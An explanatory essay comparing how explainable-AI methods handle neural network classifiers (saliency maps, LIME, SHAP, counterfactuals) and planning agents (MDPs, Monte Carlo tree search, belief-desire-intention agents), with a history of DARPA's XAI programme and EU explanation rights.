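# Explaining AI agents that plan and act, compared with explaining neural network classifiers

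## Classifiers, reactive agents and search-based agents

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a certain output or took a certain action. These explanations are needed because engineers now train neural networks instead of writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network performs well, and a doctor who reads those numbers will not learn why the network classified a patient as having the flu.

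Most of the field's best-known methods explain classifiers. A classifier learns from labelled examples to map one input to one output, such as a photograph to "dog" or a loan application to "refuse". An agent, such as a chess program or a delivery robot, takes a series of actions in an environment in pursuit of a goal or reward. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a series of related decisions, each of which may depend on earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states. By that definition, a classifier makes a series of only one decision.

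### What a classifier explanation contains

A classifier is a function $y = f(x)$, where $x$ might be the pixels of a photograph and $y$ a label or the probability of a label. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calls this the static setting, and includes networks with internal loops as long as the system is judged by one prediction at a time. Explanations in this setting are usually post-hoc, which means they are produced after training or after the decision, without changing the system.

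A saliency map is a picture of which pixels matter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take an image $I_0$ and the network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$, and compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the size of each entry of $w$ (for a colour image, the largest across each pixel's colour channels). It is brightest where a tiny change to a pixel would change the score most. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network.

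*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches, runs the classifier on each copy, and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model with only a handful of non-zero weights to the results. The user gets a short weighted list. For a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu, "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour and "no fatigue" counts against. The paper also applies LIME to a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject but appeared almost only in the atheism examples.

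SHAP also returns a score for each feature, but the scores have to add up. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the average prediction and reveal the features of the input one at a time, noting how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order of revealing can matter, so they average over all orders. With $F$ the set of features and $f_x(S)$ the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

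$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants a 60% chance of approval on average, but gives one applicant 30%. SHAP might assign −25 points to her income, −10 to her short credit history and +5 to her steady job. These scores sum to −30, the difference between her chance and the average. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive scoring method that always matches this difference, gives absent features a score of zero, and never lowers a feature's score when the model relies on it more. Computing the scores exactly requires a sum over every subset of features, so in practice people approximate them.

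Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are all feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change to the input that would have altered the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have made the loan if they earned £45,000. Ideally the change is the smallest one that alters the output, though Wachter and colleagues add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one, since people can change some facts about themselves and not others.

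### Acting over time

The standard mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, present it as a loop. At time $t$ the agent receives a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state $S_{t+1}$. The environment's behaviour consists of the probabilities

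$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr\{S_{t+1}=s',\, R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\, A_t=a\}$$

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The sequence $S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, \dots$ is the trajectory.

Reward is how a designer tells the agent what to achieve. It should not also tell the agent how. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Nor does the agent aim at the next reward only. It tries to maximise the return, the total of future rewards:

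$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate, and a low $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for little. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action in a state, $q_\pi(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows the policy afterwards. The value of the state itself, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return it can expect if it follows the policy from the start, which is the average of the action values weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action:

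$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s] = \sum_a q_\pi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

A small example makes these definitions concrete. A robot stands at a junction. It earns 10 for reaching a depot and pays 1 for every step. The left path takes 2 steps, but with probability 0.3 the robot ends in a ditch on the second step, which costs 20 and ends the run. The right path takes 5 steps and is safe. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) there are three ways the run can go:

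| Path | Outcome | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Depot | 0.7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Left | Ditch | 0.3 | −20 − 2 = −22 |
| Right | Depot | 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The action values at the junction are therefore $0.7 \times 10 - 2 - 0.3 \times 20 = -1$ for going left and $10 - 5 = 5$ for going right. The value of the junction itself depends on the policy. It is 5 for a robot that always turns right and 2 for one that tosses a coin. Action values also depend on the discount rate. At $\gamma = 0.5$, left is still worth −1, but right drops to about −1.3 because the depot is far enough away that its reward is heavily discounted, so the robot should turn left. The example keeps $\gamma = 1$.

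### Three ways of choosing an action

The robot could turn right because it is applying a learned policy. In training it passed through the junction many times, turning right earned more reward, and its network now gives "right" a high probability whenever the input looks like this junction. A robot that works this way is a reactive agent. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes such agents as responding to a stimulus one action at a time without a model of the world, and it puts most model-free deep reinforcement learning in this class. When it turns, the robot does not have to work out what lies down either path.

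The robot could instead follow a plan computed in advance from a model. Someone supplies the probabilities $p$, and an algorithm works out what to do before the robot moves. *Mastering Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Queensland textbook, calls this offline planning. The result can be a complete policy, which gives an action for every possible state. If each action has only one possible outcome, a fixed list of actions is enough. Once moving, the robot only looks up what to do, much as a reactive agent does, but an engineer can still consult the model used to compute the plan. However, most interesting problems have far too many states to solve in full beforehand.

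A search-based agent waits until it has to act before it plans, which is called online planning. It uses its model to generate and compare possible futures from the current state, takes one action, observes the resulting state, and searches again from there. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use chess to contrast online and offline planning. Offline, the program can take as long as it likes before the game, while online it has seconds or minutes per move and usually finds an action for the current position only. The model can be a simulator that the agent runs forward rather than a table of probabilities, which helps when the rules are easy to code but the probabilities are hard to calculate.

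Real systems mix these. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, combined trained neural networks with a search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace it to two 2006 papers and credit it with raising Go programs from average amateur level to an advanced one. The algorithm builds a search tree, in which nodes are states and branches are actions, by repeating four steps.

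1. Selection. Starting at the present state, the algorithm moves down the existing tree until it reaches a node with something still untried below it.
2. Expansion. It tries a new action there and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation. From the new state it plays on at random to the end of the run and adds up the rewards.
4. Backup, also known as backpropagation. It carries the result back up the path it came down, adding one to the visit count $N(s,a)$ of each action on the way and moving that action's average return $Q(s,a)$ toward the new result $G$: $\;Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{N}(G - Q)$.

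Selection has to divide its effort between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. The usual rule, UCT, tries every action once and then picks the one with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to the state. The second term is large for neglected actions, and the constant $C$ sets how much that matters. The tree comes out lopsided as a result, deep along promising lines and shallow elsewhere. When time runs out the agent takes the action with the best average. It can stop whenever it likes and still have an answer, though an early answer is less reliable.

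Suppose the robot's first iteration tries left and reaches the depot, for a return of 8, and the second tries right, for a return of 5. If the search stopped here, the robot would turn left. Both actions have one visit each, so UCT next tries left again because it has the higher average. This time the run ends in the ditch, for a return of −22, and the average for left falls from 8 to −7. With returns rescaled so that −22 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 1, and $C$ set to the commonly recommended $\sqrt{2}$, UCT now scores left at about 1.5 and right at about 2.4, so the fourth iteration tries right. Over many iterations, the average for left settles near −1. But a search that tried left only three times would have about one chance in three ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$) of never ending in the ditch.

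To save memory, MCTS normally discards the states it passed through during simulation and keeps only the total, so some of what a person might later ask the robot about is gone. After the three iterations above, the tree contains the ditch but only the first of the five steps to the right. The other four are only counted in the total of 5. Once the robot has turned right, a typical implementation keeps the part of the tree below that turn and deletes the rest, including the ditch.

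### Questions about a right turn

A bystander sees the robot pass the short path and take the long one. Some of what she might ask, she could ask about a classifier too:

- Which parts of the camera image or the map made the difference?
- What would have had to be otherwise for it to turn left? (With a ditch probability of $p$, left is worth $8 - 30p$, so $p$ would have to be below 0.1.)
- Why right rather than left? This is a request for a contrastive explanation, and "why wolf rather than husky?" has the same form. The answer for the robot, though, can mention things that have not happened yet.

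Other questions would never come up about a classifier:

- What is the robot trying to reach?
- What does it expect to happen on the way there, and what did it expect on the left?
- What will it do if something blocks the right path?
- If it arrives late, did events depart from the plan, or did the robot change the plan?
- Did it look down the left path before rejecting it, and how far?

Sado and colleagues imagine a supervisor asking a robot similar questions when it returns from exploring. They call explanations of this kind goal-driven and contrast them with data-driven explanations, which trace an output to its input, though researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two. A refused loan applicant may also ask what the bank was hoping to achieve, but her question is about the bank's lending, a long series of decisions in which the classifier's output is a single action,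 as Baier and colleagues would put it.

The last question on the list, about how far the robot looked, applies only if the robot searched or its planner did so beforehand. A reactive robot assigned some probability to turning left and did not examine the left path any further.

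## Explaining a prediction and explaining an action

### Data-driven and goal-driven explanation

Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Agents and Robots*, define data-driven explanation as explaining a "black-box" model's decision by its input data. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP all fit this definition. They define goal-driven explanation as a field of research that builds agents and robots able to explain their behaviour to a lay user. Sado and colleagues adopt both definitions almost unchanged.

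Data-driven explanation is defined by what an explanation refers to, while goal-driven explanation is defined by which systems give explanations and who receives them, with no mention of goals. A robot that runs on a neural network can therefore easily fall under both definitions.

Anjomshoae and colleagues use "goal-driven XAI" interchangeably with "explainable agency", a term from Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. Langley and colleagues have in mind a military robot that plans and carries out a mission and then attends a debriefing, where it answers a supervisor's questions. They expect this to be much harder than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system might. Their explainable agent needs four abilities:

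- It can explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose as it did.
- It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the listener needs.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted.
- It can put all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

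To do this, the agent needs what Langley and colleagues call an episodic memory, a record of the states, actions and values it considered while planning and of what it then did. They assume that the agent plans by search. In 2017 they knew of no system with all four abilities. A reactive robot lacks the first ability because it considers no alternatives. A robot that uses ordinary MCTS considers alternatives but deletes most of them after each move.

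Baier and colleagues divide the subject by what needs explaining, and they find three objects. For the robot that turned right at the junction, they would be:

- The decision sequence, which includes the robot's goals and the states it expects to pass through. (It turned right to reach the depot without risking the ditch.)
- The algorithm. (It ran some thousands of simulations and took the action with the best average.)
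- The environment, as the robot's model represents it. (Its model gives the left path a 0.3 chance of ending in the ditch, although workers filled the ditch last week.)

A classifier also has an algorithm to explain, and Baier and colleagues' definition covers it as a sequence of one decision. They consider this case less interesting to explain, because it makes no sense to ask how a one-shot system reasoned about the consequences of its action. But refusing a loan is also a single action within the bank's lending, so whether a system counts as sequential depends partly on where the person asking draws its boundary.

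### The case for citing purposes

Many researchers hold that an explanation of an agent's action should cite what the action was for. They base this on how people explain each other's behaviour. According to Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, people mostly explain intentional behaviour by reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and valuings (judgements of what is better or worse) in light of which someone formed an intention to act. Suppose Jessie punishes her son. Someone might explain this by saying that she thought he had broken the window, or that she is a tyrant. Only the belief about the window is a reason, because Jessie could have used it in deciding what to do. She is unlikely to have decided to punish him on the grounds that she is a tyrant. If her tyranny did lead her to punish him, it belongs to what Knobe and Malle call the causal history of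 her reason.

The same distinction applies to the robot. The ditch on the left is a candidate reason for turning right, while the higher reward that right turns earned during training is causal history.

The next premise is that people also treat machines as intentional. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that one can explain any event from the physical stance (by physics), the design stance (by what something was built to do) or the intentional stance (by beliefs and goals). According to *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, he held that only pragmatic considerations favour one stance over another.

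Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested which stance people take toward self-driving cars. They made short bird's-eye animations of 14 traffic scenarios, each with one blue car. In one, for example, the car turns right at a corner that blocks its view and stops for pedestrians. In the first study, 54 people watched seven scenarios each, learned where the blue car was going, and wrote answers to four prompts:

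| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the car did |
| Teleological (about purpose) | Why it took these actions over others to reach its goal |
| Mechanistic | How the scenario influenced it to take these actions |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the scenario that would make it act differently |

Gyevnar and colleagues described the car as self-driving to half the writers and just as a "car" to the other half. In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 answers to the last three prompts. They judged how much each answer was about the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how detailed, satisfying and complete it was. The researchers averaged the ratings for detail, satisfaction and completeness into a quality score.

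Answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored only slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10). Whatever the prompt, raters gave higher scores to answers they thought were about the car's goals, and this was the best predictor of quality among the features measured. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases expressing purpose, such as "waited to" or "in order to". Whether the writer thought the car was self-driving made no difference to quality or perceived purpose.

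I would expect a defender of purposes to lean on the comparison between prompts, but purposes did not beat mechanisms there.

The evidence for purposes in particular is a correlation between two judgements by the same raters. The counterfactual prompt was also at a disadvantage because it asked writers to change the scenario rather than explain the car's behaviour. All three questions used for the quality score described the car as self-driving, so the comparison between human and machine shows that people write about the two in the same way, but not how raters would have judged explanations of a human driver.

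Still, the result differs from findings on simpler systems. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a study by Celar and Byrne of a program that decided whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants found the counterfactual "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" more satisfying than a statement of what caused the result. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals of this form suit agents less well because they change the cause and leave out the purpose. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" has the same form as the bank's advice to earn £45,000. "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" changes the action instead, so it gives the purpose of stopping. A photograph classifier's label cannot be explained this way, because the classifier does not choose labels for their consequences.

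Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues conclude from these premises, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, that designers should explain autonomous systems in the concepts people use to explain themselves. Gyevnar and colleagues add a reason that does not depend on people's preferences. Purposes stay the same when circumstances change, so a driver who intends to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed. Someone who knows the purpose can therefore predict behaviour in situations they have never seen. This works only if the agent pursues the goal across those situations. If a barrier blocks the right-hand path, a search-based robot will look for another way to the depot, but a reactive robot that never met a barrier in training might drive into it.

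### Satisfying but false

An explanation can therefore satisfy people and still be false. The study of the blue car could not detect this, because participants were explaining an animation, not how a particular driving system worked. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction ratings can diverge from objective measures, such as how well the listener can then predict the system. Sado and colleagues cite a study by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations users rated as good did not always help them predict. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that a company could abuse explanations after a crash by describing what its car "wanted" in order to draw attention away from the car's designers.

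Leaving purposes out of an explanation would not remove the problem. Anjomshoae and colleagues point out that users who get no explanation make up their own, which may not match what the system did.

It is also unclear when an explanation by reasons is false. Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that someone can take Dennett's intentional stance toward a robot without believing that the robot's beliefs really exist. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, doubts that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes even in humans, and argues that the experimental evidence fits Gilbert Ryle's view of beliefs as patterns of living that put behaviour in context. On that view, "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" is true if the car reliably avoids pedestrians in many different conditions. An engineer looking for a fault also needs to know whether the car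 braked because its software detected the pedestrian, which is a question about faithfulness.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that measures the pattern without opening the agent. An analyst watches the agent act and counts how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, and where it ends up. This gives the probability of each step:

$$P(s', a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

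The analyst then proposes desires the agent might have, such as stopping at stop signs. The agent's "intention" to fulfil a desire from a given state is the probability that it will eventually do so, summed over all the paths from that state that fulfil the desire. Montese and her colleagues applied this method to real driving data. One explanation it yields is that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions.

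Montese notes that the number mixes up how much the agent is drawn to something with how easy that thing is to reach. At the junction, a robot that tosses a coin reaches the depot with probability $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.85$, so it has a high "intention" to get there even though it chose its path at random. Montese therefore proposes also computing the highest intention the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. Here that is 1, and the gap between 0.85 and 1 shows that the robot is not doing all it could. The comparison still cannot distinguish a robot that chooses to turn right every time from one whose steering has jammed to the right, since both score 1.

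### Agents that store their reasons

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are a better answer to the objection, because engineers build them to choose actions by consulting stored beliefs and goals. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) models such a robot as a set of possible states, its current beliefs, its goals and a library of plan templates. An intention is a plan the robot has committed to. In AgentSpeak, a common programming language for these agents, each plan has a trigger and a condition that must hold before the agent may adopt it.

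*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) defines an explanation as a set of factors of three types:

$$F ::= D{:}N \;\mid\; B{:}C \;\mid\; V{:}N_1 < N_2$$

The notation $D{:}N$ means a desire for goal $N$, $B{:}C$ means a belief that condition $C$ held, and $V{:}N_1 < N_2$ means a valuing, which is a preference for $N_2$ over $N_1$. The running example is an agent that fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. To explain the trip to the kitchen, the program searches upward through the agent's tree of goals from that action and finds the desire for coffee. It then collects the conditions that made the trip possible or favoured it over the alternatives. If the agent could also have gone to a shop, the explanation might include a preference for coffee from the kitchen.

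*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a similar design for a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. All sensor information passes through a central unit that contains both the BDI agent and an explainer. Suppose the rover is heading for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The explainer can report the belief that there was an obstacle and the rule against collisions, because the agent dropped its plan for exactly these reasons. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the explainer makes the agent try out the instruction without moving and reports which condition blocked it, for instance that X is too close to a drum.

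These explanations are faithful in a way that the explanations of the blue car could not be, because the program tested its stored belief in an obstacle when it chose. An engineer can check this by deleting the belief, running the program again and seeing whether the rover still turns away. The record matters because the decisions of BDI agents can be hard to interpret from behaviour alone, as Davies and Esfandiari observe in *Ex-Plan*. Their method answers "why X rather than Y?" by going back through the agent's plans and execution trace.

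Even a faithful explanation can mislead, because the explainer has to select factors from the log and leave others out. In a survey reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko found that people particularly liked explanations that include valuings and that explanations with a single factor were too short. Evidence on what listeners want is still limited. Luckcuck and colleagues caution that two studies favouring explanations by goals had only 30 and 38 participants, and that in one of them people may have preferred those explanations because they were longer.

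A stored belief can also be wrong. Luckcuck and colleagues limit neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects, so the "obstacle" may be a shadow that a vision network misread. An engineer would need a data-driven explanation of that network to explain why the rover believed there was an obstacle. The rover's explanations also go no further than its plan library. People wrote the plans before the mission, and only they can explain why the rover should go to C when something blocks the way to B.

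### A loan classifier, a chess network and a thermostat

Sado and colleagues call BDI agents deliberative because these agents keep a symbolic model of the world and use it to decide how to reach their goals. They also review reactive agents and hybrids, such as a robot that explores reactively to find waypoints and then uses them to plan its later movements. Their review counts all three classes as goal-driven, which sometimes makes it hard to distinguish goal-driven from data-driven explanation.

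Suppose a bank's classifier refuses most people with short credit histories, and such people learn of this and stop applying. The classifier's outputs now change its later inputs, just as the robot's turn changes what its camera sees next. Explaining why the bank has so few young customers requires an account of the whole sequence, which SHAP scores for single refusals don't provide. But the classifier did not refuse anyone in order to keep others away, since it would return the same score for the same form even if refusals had no effect on later applications. The purposes here are the bank's, and Gyevnar and colleagues think a refused applicant may well be entitled to hear about the bank's monetary goals. If the bank had instead trained the system by reinforcement learning to maximise profit over ten years, the refusals would depend, through training, on their effect on who applies next.

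A chess network that plays without search takes a position and returns a probability for each move. It is a classifier if engineers trained it on positions labelled with grandmasters' moves, and a reactive agent if they trained it by reinforcement learning on wins and losses. Networks trained in these two ways could have the same architecture and play the same moves. A commentator who says that either one moved its knight to attack the queen may be describing its play correctly, and she can check by moving the queen and seeing where the knight goes. But unlike the BDI rover, neither network keeps a list of goals where she could look up the attack, and neither compares possible futures unless it has learned to do so in its layers.

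A thermostat stores a target temperature, measures the room and switches on the heating when the room is too cold. "It believed the room was at 17 degrees and wanted 20" is a faithful explanation by the standard that BDI agents meet, because a stored reading and a stored target produced the action. If sunlight warms the sensor, a false belief even explains why the heating stayed off. Hardly anyone needs to explain a thermostat this way, because its mechanism takes one sentence to describe. An agent doesn't need to be clever to store its reasons, and a simple one may store them more plainly than a chess network that beats every human.

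### Three questions under one name

"Goal-driven" thus covers three questions that have separate answers: how the system decides, whether the thing to explain is one output or a sequence, and who is asking. The examples so far differ on how they decide and on whether their outputs form a connected sequence:

| System | How it decides | Do its outputs affect its later inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | Maps an image to a label | No |
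| Loan classifier | Maps an application to a label | Yes, through who applies |
| Chess network without search | Maps a position to a move | Yes |
| Thermostat | Compares a reading with a stored target | Yes |
| BDI rover | Checks its beliefs against the conditions of its plans | Yes |
| Search-based robot | Compares possible futures | Yes |

Both experts and lay people ask for explanations of agents and of classifiers, though definitions often tie the audience to the type of system. Anjomshoae and colleagues include the lay user in their definition of goal-driven explanation. The book *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice* separates explainable agency from interpretable machine learning partly by audience: interpretable machine learning typically serves an expert who wants insight into a learned model, while explainable agency serves a broader group that includes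 end users. But engineers also need to understand agents, and Yan, Burattini and colleagues write for both engineers and users in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*. The people who ask about classifiers also include non-experts, such as the refused loan applicant.

One accident can raise both kinds of question. If the rover hits a drum, its operator needs to know that it believed the way was clear, and the engineer who trained its vision network needs to know what in the camera image produced that belief.

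## Why explanation research concentrated on classifiers

Researchers built AI systems that could explain themselves long before anyone trained a deep network, and some of those systems were agents. The modern field nevertheless concentrated on classifiers. Baier and colleagues attribute this largely to a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The programme began with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). Funding is the best documented of the likely causes. Three others are plausible but have less evidence behind them. People may have thought older, rule-based programs needed no further explanation, the law may have encouraged questions about single decisions, and researchers may have found one input with one output easier to study.

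### Programs that could show their reasoning

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules they had written with doctors. When the program prompted a doctor for information, such as whether a culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to it. The answers came from a trace, a record of the rules the program had used, so they were faithful in the same way as the BDI rover's report of an obstacle.

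William Swartout showed that a trace can be faithful and still leave out what a doctor wants to know. He studied a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium and could report that it had done so, but it could not explain that high calcium and digitalis together can upset the heart's rhythm. The programmers knew this when they wrote the rule, but left it out because the rule worked without it. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from a store of medical facts and recorded which facts each step was based on. The BDI rover, whose plans don't include the reasons they were written that way, could benefit from a similar approach.

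Lewis Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) describes an agent that played a simulated fighter pilot. To explain a decision after a flight, the agent recalled the situation, made the decision again under altered versions of it, and noted which alterations changed the result. LIME, which appeared 22 years later, does much the same to a classifier.

DARPA cites all of this work. It says that early systems reasoned with symbols people could more or less read, and that a trace of their inferences became the basis for explanation. So the funders did believe that symbolic systems were easier to explain. I don't find it a very strong inference that this belief led researchers to neglect planners. Swartout had shown that a trace was not enough, and Johnson's pilot had to experiment on itself to find the reasons for its actions. DARPA also complained that the early systems were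 too expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world, which may be why interest in expert systems faded. But that doesn't explain the neglect of planning and search, which engineers went on using, for example in AlphaGo, which was searching through Go positions in the year of the call.

### The DARPA programme

The call came out in August 2016, for a four-year programme that was to start in May 2017. DARPA justified its focus on learned systems by writing that "the most critical and most opaque components are based on machine learning". This is direct evidence that the money followed opacity. But an opaque system need not be a classifier. DARPA counted reinforcement learning among the opaque techniques too, and set one of the programme's two problem areas aside for agents:

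| | Data analytics | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learns | To classify events in video, images and other data | A policy for a simulated autonomous system |
| Who needs the explanation | An intelligence analyst deciding which of the system's finds to pursue | A test operator deciding how to use the system in future missions |
| Test material suggested | Published datasets, such as those on Kaggle | Simulators, such as OpenAI Gym |
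| Teams working on this area only | 5 | 3 |

The team numbers come from a 2019 account by David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha. Three more teams worked on both areas, making 11 in all, so eight teams worked on data analytics and six on autonomy. The programme leaned only modestly toward classifiers. If the field's priorities had depended only on funding, agents would have had a good share of the early results.

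The research that DARPA held up as promising concentrated even more on classifiers. The call describes three strategies: changing deep networks so that they learn features people can recognise, using kinds of model that are easier to read, and fitting an approximate model to a black box from the outside, as LIME does. None of the examples, which include work on recognising events in video and on predicting strokes, explains an agent's action. DARPA also ranked what an explanation system might achieve. The most basic level was explaining a model's individual decisions, which a team could do without dealing with sequences of decisions. The next level was conveying the strengths and weaknesses of the whole model, and the one after that was letting users correct its mistakes.

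The programme allowed planners but treated them as secondary. For autonomy, DARPA ideally wanted policies learned by reinforcement learning. It expected autonomous systems to contain planning modules too, and allowed explanations to cover them. But each prototype was supposed to include a machine-learning technique, so a team whose robot searched with a hand-coded simulator, like the one at the junction, would have had to add a learned component before it could apply.

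This evidence shows what DARPA intended. Baier and colleagues, who know the subject well, judge that the agency shaped the field, but they offer no measurements. The dates suggest that research had already begun to concentrate on classifiers before DARPA's call. Simonyan and colleagues published saliency maps three years earlier, and DARPA cites LIME as an existing example of what it wanted. The term "explainable AI" is also older than the call and came from work on agents. Researchers usually credit it to a 2004 paper by Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso about computer-controlled soldiers in a training simulation.

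### The right to an explanation

Someone who is refused a loan by a bank wants to know why. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers disagree about how much explanation the GDPR requires, but it influenced some research on classifiers. For example, the paper by Wachter and colleagues that proposed counterfactual explanations is subtitled *Automated Decisions and the GDPR*.

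Article 86 of the AI Act is more explicit. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on a high-risk AI system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. The one exception is critical infrastructure, where one would most expect to find systems that act continuously, such as a power grid controller.

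Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is probably of little use yet. A July amendment to the Act left the article unchanged but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying a system as high-risk among those postponed, and Article 86 depends on that classification. High-risk systems on the market before the new date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never owe a refused applicant an explanation under this article. The GDPR may also change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that a separate draft law amending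 it was still before the European Parliament in August.

Both laws start from a single decision about one person. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems also focus on individual decisions. Kowalski describes them as treating several AI systems as one if their joint outputs influence such a decision. A list of feature scores is well suited to explaining a single decision, but Article 86 doesn't require such a list. Suppose an agent plans a warehouse's shifts for a year and a worker loses her job because of the shifts it gave her. The "main elements" of that decision might well include the agent's goal.

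It is hard to show that the law caused the concentration on classifiers. The AI Act dates from 2024, far too late to have caused it. The GDPR is early enough to have mattered, but Anjomshoae and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason for the growth of research on agents, so it could have encouraged both kinds of research. Their figures also give little sign that Europe drove this growth, since American researchers contributed to 33 of the 62 papers on agents that they reviewed, more than researchers from all European countries combined.

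### The cost of testing an explanation

Suppose a network labels a photograph "wolf" and LIME attributes the label to a patch of snow. A researcher can test this explanation by greying out the snow and running the network again. The network gives the same picture the same score every time, so she needs only one run to see how the change affects the score.

Now suppose she wants to test the robot's claim that it turned right because going left is worth only −1. If she has only a simulator, she must send the robot left many times, because each run returns either 8 or −22. The standard deviation of these returns is $30\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 13.7$. To estimate their average to within 1 point with 95% confidence, she needs about $(1.96 \times 13.7)^2$ runs, or roughly 720. This path has only two steps, and the robot has nothing further to decide after turning left. On a longer path, she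 would also have to specify what the robot does at every later junction, and she would have to rerun the simulations for a different policy.

The idea that such demands steered researchers toward classifiers is an inference, though DARPA's call for proposals supports it indirectly. DARPA could point to a variety of published datasets and open test problems for data analytics, but it was still considering which simulators to use for autonomy, and it asked applicants to describe the simulator, the missions, and the policies to be learned.

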